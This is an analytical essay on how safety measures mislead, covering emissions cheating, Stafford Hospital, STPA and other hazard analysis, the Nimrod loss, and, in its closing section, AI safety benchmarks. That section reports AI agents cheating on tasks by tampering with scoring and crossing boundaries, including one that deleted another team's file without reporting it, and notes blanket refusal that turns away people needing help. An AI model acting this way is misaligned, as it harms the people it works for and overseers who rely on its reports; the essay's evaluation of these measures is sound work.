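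Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory, so a more accurate laboratory instrument would not have revealed the problem.

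Manufacturers can produce a gap between test and road emissions without illegal software. A company can tune an engine to the speeds and temperatures of a predictable test and give less attention to other conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation reported in 2014 that modern diesel cars in Europe emitted, on average, about seven times the legal limit on the road. The European Union began to require on-road tests in 2017. Campbell had described the same problem among teaching contractors in Texarkana, who earned more when their pupils' scores rose and taught them the answers to questions in the final test. Developers who train an AI model against a safety measure similarly risk improving its score without making it safer.

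### Rewarding luck

A target can mislead even if everyone behaves honestly. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a measure that equals the true goal plus random error. Selecting the highest scores then means selecting partly for high error, which they point out is unavoidable with any imperfect measure.

If a company has 100 equally safe sites, each averaging two injuries a year, and injuries follow a Poisson distribution, about 14 sites will have no injuries in a given year and about 5 will have five or more. If the company gives the 14 a prize and reprimands the 5, both groups will still average two injuries per site the next year. The prize will seem to have made the winners complacent and the reprimand will seem to have worked, although neither had any effect.

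If the sites really differ in safety, the 14 will be somewhat safer than average, and the company can learn something from them, but they will not be as safe as their record makes them look.

### Stafford Hospital

The failure at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands supports both the critics of measurement and its defenders. The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries into Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran the hospital, and reported in 2010 and 2013. Between 2005 and 2009, staff left patients in soiled sheets, put food and water out of their reach, and did not answer their calls for help getting to the toilet. Relatives did some of the nursing.

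The trust's leaders wanted foundation status, which offered more independence from central government but required sound finances. In 2006–07 they set out to save £10 million, about 8 per cent of turnover, and cut more than 150 posts at a hospital that was already short of nurses. The trust won foundation status in February 2008. It also had to meet a national target to admit, move or send home 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours. The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator of care quality, reported in 2009 that receptionists with no clinical training assessed patients on arrival, and that doctors left seriously ill patients in order to treat minor cases close to the four-hour limit. A nurse, Helene Donnelly, told Francis that senior nurses had instructed staff to falsify waiting times. The emergency department therefore illustrates both parts of Campbell's law.

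Francis concluded that the trust had sacrificed acceptable care in pursuit of waiting-time targets, financial balance and foundation status. He also blamed the board, a culture that tolerated poor standards, and regulators who relied on the trust's assurances. The targets can't be the whole explanation, because every other emergency department in England had the same four-hour limit.

The first widely published warning was a statistic. In April 2007 Dr Foster, a company that compares hospitals, gave the trust a hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) of 127 for 2005–06. The ratio is

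HSMR = 100 × observed deaths ÷ expected deaths

Analysts calculate the expected deaths by applying national death rates to the hospital's patients, according to their diagnosis, age, other illnesses and whether they were admitted as emergencies. A ratio of 127 means 27 per cent more deaths than expected.

The trust's leaders blamed poor record-keeping, which was plausible. Suppose a hospital has 635 deaths against 500 expected, a ratio of 127. If its clerks have been leaving heart failure and diabetes out of patients' records, the patients look healthier on paper than they are. Complete records might raise the expected deaths to 600, which would lower the ratio to 106 without any change in care.

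The regional health authority commissioned researchers at the University of Birmingham to examine the method. Mohammed, Lilford and colleagues studied four West Midlands hospitals with ratios between 88 and 140 and published their results in the *BMJ* in 2009. They found that the same recorded illness or emergency admission was associated with different risks of death at different hospitals, apparently because the hospitals recorded and admitted patients differently. Adjusting for recorded illness and emergency admission could therefore increase the bias it was meant to remove. The researchers called the claim that the ratio reflected quality of care "less than credible". Brian Jarman of Imperial College London, who had developed the ratio, defended it. Jarman's unit had also sent the trust alerts about high death rates for particular conditions.

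The Healthcare Commission did not accept the trust's explanation and opened an investigation in spring 2008. Its staff read case notes, interviewed patients and relatives, and observed the emergency department. Relatives had been complaining for some time, and Julie Bailey, whose mother had died at the hospital in 2007, had organised a campaign. The death rates helped prompt the investigation, but the investigators established what was wrong from the notes, interviews and visits.

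Newspapers then reported that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died because of poor care. The figures came from subtracting expected deaths from observed ones, and Francis warned in 2010 that it was unsafe to infer any number of avoidable deaths from them. The subtraction attributes any error in the risk adjustment to the quality of care. A 2012 modelling study by Girling, Lilford and colleagues estimated that if 6 per cent of hospital deaths were preventable, at most about 1 in 11 hospitals with extreme ratios of observed to expected deaths would be among the worst for preventable deaths.

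In 2015, Hogan and colleagues found no significant association between an English hospital trust's avoidable deaths and its mortality ratio. Doctors reviewed 100 deaths at each of 34 trusts and judged 3.6 per cent of them avoidable. But this was a weak test, because a typical trust had only three or four avoidable deaths in its sample, too few to rank it reliably.

The trust's leaders had good reason to doubt the mortality ratio, but they should still have investigated. Reading 50 sets of case notes would have taken little effort, and it would have been worthwhile even if most such alarms are false. When Bruce Keogh, the health service's medical director, sent teams to 14 trusts with persistently high ratios in 2013, the problems they found led to special measures for 11. Nobody sent similar teams to trusts with ordinary ratios, so we don't know how many of those would have failed too. The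 ratio would also be a bad target, because a hospital can lower it by recording more of its dying patients as receiving palliative care, which raises the number of expected deaths.

### A target that saved lives

The four-hour limit that did such harm at Stafford seems to have saved lives in England as a whole. Hospital records show a large spike in the number of patients who leave the emergency department just before four hours. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, the economists Gruber, Hoe and Stoye used the rest of the distribution of waiting times to estimate how long those patients would have waited without the target, and how many would have died. They found that the target cut affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and their death rate by about 14 per cent.

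Doctors did change their decisions to meet the limit, as a critic of targets would predict. For example, they admitted more patients to wards. The economists think that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, explain most of the benefit. The exact percentage is uncertain because they had to estimate what would have happened without the target. Their result is still much better evidence of the target's usual effect than the record of one disastrous hospital.

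Another English target had more ambiguous results. In 2004 the government told hospitals to halve bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, by 2008. The National Audit Office found that these infections fell by 57 per cent. The number of death certificates mentioning MRSA in England and Wales also fell, from 1,652 in 2006 to 292 in 2012, so hospitals had not simply stopped reporting the infections. However, researchers in Oxfordshire found that the local decline had begun before hospitals stepped up infection control and affected only certain strains. Infections with the non-resistant form of the bacterium, which had no target, hardly fell. Hospitals may have concentrated on the infection they had to count, or the resistant strains may have been dying out anyway.

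The four-hour target had some advantages that an injury target usually lacks. Long waits can harm patients directly, so a hospital that really shortens them does some good even if its managers care only about the score, whereas leaving a sprain out of a log protects nobody. Most hospitals could also meet the limit honestly, though Stafford was trying to do so while cutting staff. A large contractor with a target of zero injuries has no honest way to meet it. Finally, the economists could check the result against deaths, which emergency departments did not record for the target.

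A client who wants to choose contractors by their injury rates can check those rates fairly cheaply. Probst's team found injuries missing from the employers' logs by comparing them with the insurer's records, and a client could require the same comparison before awarding a contract. The comparison wouldn't reveal injuries that workers hid from everyone, and it wouldn't protect the time a supervisor spends on relief valves.

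## Do qualitative methods find what numbers miss?

An audit that corrects an injury count still can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of counting. Engineers look for such dangers by diagramming a system, questioning the people who run it and asking how each step could go wrong. These methods produce the qualitative evidence that critics of measurement want decision-makers to take seriously, and that evidence deserves the same scrutiny as the numbers.

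### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, gives the best-known argument for this kind of analysis. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes in a book quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). In *Safety-III*, she gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall. Firing it endangers nobody in the desert but may kill people in the mall.

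A more realistic example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the ground, but the legs unfolding high above the surface probably set them off. Thomas (2024) writes in *STPA Introduction* that the computer received a touchdown signal in mid-air, treated the spacecraft as landed and shut off the engines. According to INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, it was still 40 metres up. The sensors had detected a real movement and the software had followed its instructions, but those instructions did not mention that unfolding the legs could produce a false signal. The lander sent no data during its descent, so this is only the investigators' most probable explanation.

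Engineers could have tested each part of the lander separately and passed them all. Leveson claims that most major accidents happen while the system is operating with high reliability, but this seems too strong, because broken parts also contribute to major accidents. At Texas City a high-level alarm failed, and at Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open.

Studying the whole system doesn't reveal everything that can happen to it. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) concedes that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but argues that they can prevent whole classes of accidents and limit the harm from others. Lifeboats, for instance, help passengers whatever caused the ship to sink.

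### A backup cooling system in Finland

Leveson turned this view into a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions as well as failed parts. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) applies the method to a small system at the Loviisa nuclear power plant. Used fuel stays hot, so the plant keeps it in a pool of water. If the normal cooling stops, the water eventually boils, and a backup system pumps in more to replace it. Nothing in the backup system starts automatically, so people have to open the valves by hand and switch on the pump.

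The analyst first names the loss to prevent, in this case fuel melting in the pool, and then the hazards that could lead to it. Koivisto found two hazards. The water could boil down to the top of the fuel, or something could block the channels that carry water through the fuel.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to them. At Loviisa, the shift supervisor asks a field operator to connect a water source, and the operator opens the valves. Instruments send readings of the water's level and temperature to the control room.

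In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks four questions about how it could be unsafe. These are Koivisto's answers for the field operator's task of connecting the water:

| How the action could be unsafe | What the field operator might do |
|---|---|
| Not doing it | Fail to connect a water source |
| Doing it | No hazard, if the source is the right one |
| Doing it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Connect the wrong source |
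| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Fail to open the valves fully |

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The operator might fail to connect the water because a valve is stuck, or because flooding or radiation blocks the way. Someone following the wrong procedure might connect the pump to an emergency tank that is already empty. The analyst also looks for cases where people do the right thing and it doesn't work. For example, air in the pipe could wreck the pump if a severe accident kept the operator from reaching the valve that lets the air out.

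The questions help, but they don't guarantee a complete answer. The published example has no entry for connecting the right source too late, although the third question covers timing and a long enough delay would uncover the fuel. Koivisto printed only selected results, so the full analysis may include such an entry.

The plant already had a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the system, which drew on a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a list of how each part can fail and what would follow. The FMEA covered 27 components and 40 ways they could fail, and a separate study had identified four operator errors. Koivisto reports that STPA could identify all of these, but this is weaker evidence than finding them without having seen the list. STPA also described the human errors in more detail. The PRA used one probability to cover both operators not noticing that they needed the backup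 system and operators not running it properly, though the first problem might call for a better alarm and the second for better training.

Even so, Koivisto concluded that STPA seemed to offer "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". Nuclear experts liked the control diagram best, because it put information from many documents into one picture that people from different disciplines could discuss. The method produced a long list of scenarios with no way to rank them. The length of the list depended on how readily the analyst combined similar causes, which is a serious problem for anyone comparing methods by counting their findings.

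### Counting hazards

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) describes the most controlled of these comparisons. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The groups all used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. The researchers counted the software safety requirements in each group's report, which are statements of what the software must or must not do to keep the system safe.

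| Method | Average share of the requirements reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |

The paper calls these shares "recall", which normally means the proportion of all real items that a search finds. But nobody knew how many requirements a perfect analysis would have contained, and the three shares add up to 100 per cent, so they seem to show only how much each method contributed to the combined output. A requirement that two groups found would count twice, and a group could raise its share by splitting one requirement into two.

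STPA produced about 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA, but it also took longer, so it produced only about 10 per cent more per minute. The researchers checked the variety of the requirements using a classification that came partly from Leveson's own book. A student in their research group was developing software for STPA. The experiment had just three reports for each method, all by beginners, so it is only mildly encouraging for STPA.

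In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) observe that many of the earlier comparisons favouring STPA came from people who had helped to develop it. In one of these, a team including Leveson found 19 safety requirements for a new air traffic procedure that were missing from two official analyses. Those requirements may well have been worth adding, but a second team using any method might find something the first had missed.

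Sulaman and colleagues, who had not developed STPA, compared it with FMEA on a system that brakes a car automatically before a collision. Sulaman analysed the system with STPA and found 22 hazards. Beer then used FMEA without seeing those results and found 21. Many of the hazards Beer found involved software, although advocates of STPA had written that traditional methods could not identify software errors. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for failures of communication between parts. Neither analyst found any hazard from human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system.

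Even counting the hazards that both methods found was difficult. Two of Sulaman's hazards each matched two of Beer's, because Beer had divided the same problems more finely. The paper's text gives 13 shared hazards and 9 that only STPA found, but its table of matches shows 11 of each, which fits the paper's percentages.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Beer's FMEA found 19 distinct hazards, after merging those that were finely divided, and these included 11 of the 22 that STPA found. If the FMEA also found half of all the hazards in the system, there were about 38. The two analyses together found 30, which leaves about 8 that neither analyst found. This estimate assumes that the analysts worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Some hazards are obvious to everyone, so the true number missed is probably higher.

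The study can't separate the effects of the methods from those of the analysts who used them. Sulaman had at most five years' experience in the field and Beer had about twenty. If STPA allowed a relative newcomer to match a veteran, that would be an advantage, but a comparison of two analysts can't establish it. The analyst's area of expertise matters too. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, Harrington (2025) acknowledges that STPA analysts without expertise in human behaviour may miss dangerous interactions between people and machines.

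A better test would compare an analyst's list with what later goes wrong, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests. A pilot study of STPA at Google came close to this. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a Google service, and that finding them at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, also co-wrote the account of the pilot, and it is easier to see that a defect is dangerous after it has caused an incident.

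On this evidence, STPA is a good way to find hazards, and engineers have some reason to use it alongside older methods. The evidence does not show that it can replace them.

### Asking operators and watching them

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) as a structured form of team brainstorming from the 1960s. Five or six people with different expertise usually go through a design, applying words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to what should happen at each point. For the tower at Texas City, "no flow out" would lead them to ask what could stop the flow, how high the liquid would rise and how anyone would notice. An operator may know that a valve often stays closed during a restart, and an engineer may know what the relief valves would do if liquid reached them.

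The gas plant and refinery disasters support opposite views of HAZOP. Esso planned a HAZOP study of its Longford gas plant but never carried it out, and the Royal Commission found that this omission contributed to the explosion. BP carried out a HAZOP study of the Texas City refinery unit in 1993 and updated it in 1998 and 2003, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that these studies had not adequately identified the consequences of overfilling the tower.

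Some dangers are easier to see by watching people work than by discussing a design. The board found that most of the tower's start-ups in the five years before the explosion had involved abnormally high liquid levels and pressures. An observer at one of these start-ups could have learned that the written procedure was a poor guide to what operators did.

Airlines have made such observation systematic. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the problems that arise, the crew's mistakes and how the crew handles both. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observers see. Continental Airlines did this in 1996, changed its training and repeated the exercise in 2000. Without the observers, it might not have known what to change. According to a 2002 manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization, approaches to landing that broke the airline's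 rules for a stable descent fell by 70 per cent. The exercise had no comparison group, and pilots may fly more carefully with an observer behind them, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the training.

### The Nimrod

A safety case brings findings like these together in an argument. Its advantage over a bare injury rate is that a reader can look for weak steps in the reasoning. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

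Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The pipe was part of a duct that carried hot air between the engines so that the crew could restart them in flight. SPE, a petroleum engineers' society, notes that it ran close to fuel pipes. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* dates the design flaws behind the accident to 1969, 1979 and 1989.

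Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official review of the Nimrod loss, published in 2009. According to its summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's finding that the safety case cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". BAE had presented its part as complete while leaving roughly 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

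The people who wrote the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is evidence only about the conditions it covers. The last of the three design flaws dated from 1989, so the aircraft had flown without it for about half of those years.

The Nimrod case also shows that numbers can reveal what a written analysis misses. The analysis rated a fuel leak as "improbable", meaning that it might happen to one aircraft in the fleet's lifetime. Service records showed an average of about 40 leaks a year. Not all of them were near the hot duct, but anyone who had counted them would have known that the rating was wrong.

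The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. According to Risktec, Haddon-Cave wanted them to be succinct, home-grown and easy to understand, among other things. A short safety case by people who know the aircraft is easier to check than a long one by consultants, but its writers can still set out to confirm what they already believe.

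### Reviews that always reassure

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017), the safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander describe a related problem. They use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives assurance but cannot reveal danger. The work may take years and follow every rule, but it would have reassured people even if the system had been unsafe.

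Suppose officials are 90 per cent confident that an aircraft is safe and order a review that approves 95 per cent of safe aircraft. If the review also approves 95 per cent of dangerous ones, its approval should leave their confidence at 90 per cent. If it approves only 30 per cent of dangerous ones, their confidence should rise to about 97 per cent. A reader who sees only the approval can't tell which kind of review produced it.

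The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case expected to find a safe aircraft. That expectation seems to have shaped their work, which left most of the hazards unresolved. Numbers can have the same fault, as those on the boards at Longford did.

Counting could improve qualitative work. For example, an organisation could test its reviewers by secretly adding ten known hazards to a design and counting how many they find. If they found none, the organisation should not be reassured by their approval. If they found eight, the result would be encouraging but imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate of 44 to 97 per cent. The planted hazards would also have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

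### Formulas and experts

However hard reviewers look for danger, someone still has to combine their findings into a judgement, using either expertise or a formula. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would succeed. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

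In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equal. This is good evidence for formulas, but much less one-sided than the survey Hubbard cites, in which models did better in 144 of 150 comparisons.

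The formulas can be very simple. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that adding up a few relevant factors with equal weights often beat expert judgement. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same case, whereas a tired or distracted expert may not. But an expert usually has to choose the factors and often has to observe them too. For example, a formula for ranking relief valves might need an operator's rating of how stiff each one feels.

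This research probably does not apply to rare accidents. The formulas in Meehl's studies passed tests against known outcomes. If a type of plant has a disaster once in 10,000 years, researchers would need about 200,000 plant-years of records to collect 20 disasters, and the plants would change in the meantime. A PRA can produce a total without those records, but that total has not passed the same kind of test.

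The shortage of accidents also makes expert judgment less reliable. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who doubted expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who defended it, tried to settle their differences in a 2009 paper. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the work has regular patterns and people have had enough feedback to learn them. Firefighters often find out within minutes whether they guessed right about a burning building, but a manager who underestimates the risk of an explosion may retire without learning of the mistake.

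Companies can apply Meehl's findings with more confidence to common events than to rare ones. If an inspector and a formula both predict which valves will fail their next test, the company can compare their accuracy within a year. It would be sensible to use whichever does better, though neither has shown any skill at predicting an explosion.

Meehl also described an exception that matters for safety. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Experts tend to see too many such exceptions, and they usually do worse when they are free to overrule a formula. But Challenger's last launch was arguably a real exception. No shuttle had flown with O-rings that cold, and the engineers had a physical reason to expect trouble. Although they had no series of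 shuttle disasters to learn from, they could repeatedly test a cold rubber ring by squeezing it between two plates.

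## What do AI safety benchmarks measure?

An AI model can answer thousands of benchmark questions overnight, and rival models can answer the same ones. The result is usually a single figure, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Getting from a concern about harm to such a figure takes several steps, and each leaves out part of the concern.

### From "harmful advice" to a score

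According to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the designers of a benchmark name a phenomenon, choose a task to represent it, score the answers with a metric and then make a claim about the phenomenon. A company worried that its chatbot will give harmful advice might use AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests that *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail.

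AIR 2024 took its list of harms from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. This gives "harmful" a definite meaning but leaves out any harm that no regulator or company had written down.

Language models then wrote most of the prompts, and people reviewed them. Each prompt is a single message, so the benchmark can't show whether a chatbot gives in after an hour of persuasion. It also can't show whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who asks an innocent question about their medication, which may have been the company's original worry.

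Another AI model scores each answer, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for a harmful one. The headline figure is the refusal rate, which is the share of answers that score 1. An ambiguous answer therefore lowers it as much as a full set of dangerous instructions. A chatbot that refused every request would score 100 per cent, though it would turn away someone who had swallowed too many pills and wanted to know what to do.

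The last step is to draw a claim from the result. If a model refused 97 per cent of a benchmark's prompts, that result describes its behaviour on those prompts. It doesn't follow that the model is "97 per cent safe", and it is hard to say what that would mean.

Bean and 28 other reviewers looked for weaknesses of this kind in 445 benchmarks for language models, most of which were not about safety. About 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

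In one of their examples, a sensible choice of task goes wrong. A benchmark of mathematical reasoning might borrow questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is little evidence of how the model handles awkward ones.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to AI a method psychologists use to check whether a test measures what it is named for. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and the pattern of scores should distinguish tests of different abilities. If a model's harmlessness score followed its mathematics score more closely than other harmlessness scores, "harmlessness" would be a poor name for what the test measures. Yu and colleagues similarly warn that safety scores may mostly reflect a model's general capability.

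### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks that do concern safety, and sorted them by how well people understood the risk:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | Abusive text |
| Expected but poorly understood | 33 | New kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards) |
| Understood in other research but neglected in safety tests | 5 | Errors on data unlike the training data |
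| Unforeseen | 2 | Herd behaviour among several interacting models |

The first row makes up 81 per cent of the total. That is less of a problem than it seems, because fixed tests are a good way to check for known faults, and nobody can write one for a danger that nobody has thought of. Developers also pay people to attack their models in new ways, and a count of benchmarks leaves that work out. The imbalance does harm when someone takes a good score to cover all four rows, and only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a clear statement of which risks they leave out.

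The scoring is a more serious weakness. Pass or fail rates are the main or only metric in 166 of the benchmarks (79 per cent). Two chatbots that each fail 5 prompts out of 100 both score 95, even if one swears at the user five times and the other gives five workable recipes for a poison. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a published policy. The other 22 rely on the designers' judgement or on labels from an AI model, or give no reason. The levels are usually ranks, so averaging them has the same fault as multiplying the ranks in a risk matrix.

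Almost all the benchmarks (198) include some acknowledgment of uncertainty, but it is typically a disclaimer. A statement that no test is perfect does little to help a reader judge whether a score of 95 is really better than 93.

### How often people ask

A refusal rate also treats every category of request as equally common. Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting it:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

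Their example uses the AIR 2024 refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. The shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations.

The last two rows of their main table don't add up. For violence and extremism it gives a refusal rate of 0.806, a share of 0.0079 and a result of 0.0115, but

(1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0015

For sexual content it gives 0.848, 0.0593 and 0.0012, but

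(1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0090

Exchanging the two shares makes both sums work, since 0.194 × 0.0593 is 0.0115 and 0.152 × 0.0079 is 0.0012. However, the paper's appendix shows that the shares were in the right rows all along. The refusal rates and the results had changed places. These are the corrected figures:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
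|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and abuse | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The error matters because the main text names violence and extremism, instead of sexual content, as the category with high exposure. The general point still holds, because the refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points while the values in the last column differ by a factor of about a thousand.

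The last column still doesn't measure harm. It is calculated as if real requests were like the benchmark's prompts, but many people who ask a chatbot for sexual content may want something much milder. It also doesn't account for severity. One reply that encourages a suicide could easily matter more than a thousand explicit stories, so a company that set its priorities by this column would probably get them wrong.

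Some of the figures also rest on very few prompts. The appendix lists self-harm refusal rates for 20 models, and every one is a multiple of 1/90, so the benchmark seems to have 90 self-harm prompts. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2 of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 0.6 to 7.7 per cent, so the 11 in the table could be anything from 3 to 39. Claude 3 Sonnet refused all 90, which gives it a calculated frequency of zero, but by the rule for clean records its true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

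Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark in which chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They calculated each model's "potential harm" by multiplying its shortcomings by the severity of the situation and the estimated number of conversations. For suicide attempts that caused injury, the potential harm of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 14 times that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

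ChatGPT's total harm score is 14 times Claude's because ChatGPT has an estimated 20 times as many of these conversations. For both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, 12.5 per cent of responses fell short of "good", and GPT-5.6 Sol's harm score per conversation is about a third lower. A health authority deciding which company to call first should use the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot should use the score per conversation.

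### The model and everything around it

All these scores measure a model by itself. Kroll and colleagues argue that a model is only one component of a deployed system, and that good scores for fairness, robustness or safety are necessary but don't establish that the system is safe. They compare treating such scores as sufficient with Boeing's argument to regulators about the flight-control function on the 737 MAX. Boeing offered the function's success on a military tanker as sufficient evidence, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

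In one of their AI examples, a medical chatbot recommends an unsuitable drug and a nurse is supposed to catch the mistake. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and a nurse who checks ten recommendations a day catches 90 per cent of the errors. Then 1 patient in 500 gets the wrong drug. If the hospital gives the same nurse a hundred recommendations a day and the catch rate falls to 50 per cent, 1 patient in 100 gets the wrong drug. The risk to each patient has risen fivefold, although the chatbot's benchmark score is the same.

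A component can also perform well at the wrong task. Kroll and colleagues cite software that American hospitals used to identify patients who needed extra care. The software used healthcare costs as a proxy for illness. Black patients in the United States have lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so it underestimated their needs. A benchmark that scored the software's cost predictions would not have revealed the problem.

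Kroll and colleagues are persuasive that a score is not enough, but they don't establish how much a score is worth. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question by looking for links between measures and harms. A measure describes an attribute of a component. If the attribute goes outside acceptable bounds, there is a hazard, which may lead to harm. One measure in the paper's collection, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A high share is a hazard for anyone who uses the model, but the score doesn't measure the harm to a person who reads the abuse.

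Of 791 measures collected from 257 papers on AI ethics, more than half assessed the model, 43 per cent its output, and a quarter how people interacted with the output (some covered more than one). Few covered a whole system, and most of those concerned energy use and emissions. Only 27 per cent came with any criterion for interpreting the result, so a developer with a score of 0.3 would often not know whether to worry. No one had traced any of the component measurements to a harm that users experienced.

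The measures may still be related to harm, but nobody in these papers had checked. The collection ends in early 2024 and mostly concerns systems built for one purpose, so newer work may be better. But the gap is large. Yorio and Moore could follow thousands of mines and test whether one year's injuries predicted the next year's deaths. The equivalent for AI would be to follow models after release and test whether those with worse scores caused more harm, adjusting for how many people used them.

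### Faults that tests do find

Developers can use benchmarks without waiting for such a study, because a test can reveal a fault that is plainly worth fixing, whatever the average score predicts. A good example is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes results from 17 benchmarks and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data.

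*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, cheat on ordinary work. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The deletion was harmful only because the other team was using the file, so this scenario includes some of the context that Kroll and colleagues say benchmarks leave out.

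The benchmark also allows comparison between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Every model faced the same scenarios, and chance can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent. A company that wants an agent to work unsupervised has a strong reason to avoid Gemini 3.8 Flash, even if nobody can say how often it would cheat in the company's own work.

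Small gaps mean much less. GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 per cent, may be no worse than Astra. An average can also hide the pattern a customer most needs to know. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0 per cent could mean that it cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the others, or that it cheated in about one run in twelve in every scenario. In the first case, it would be safe to use for most jobs but unsafe for two.

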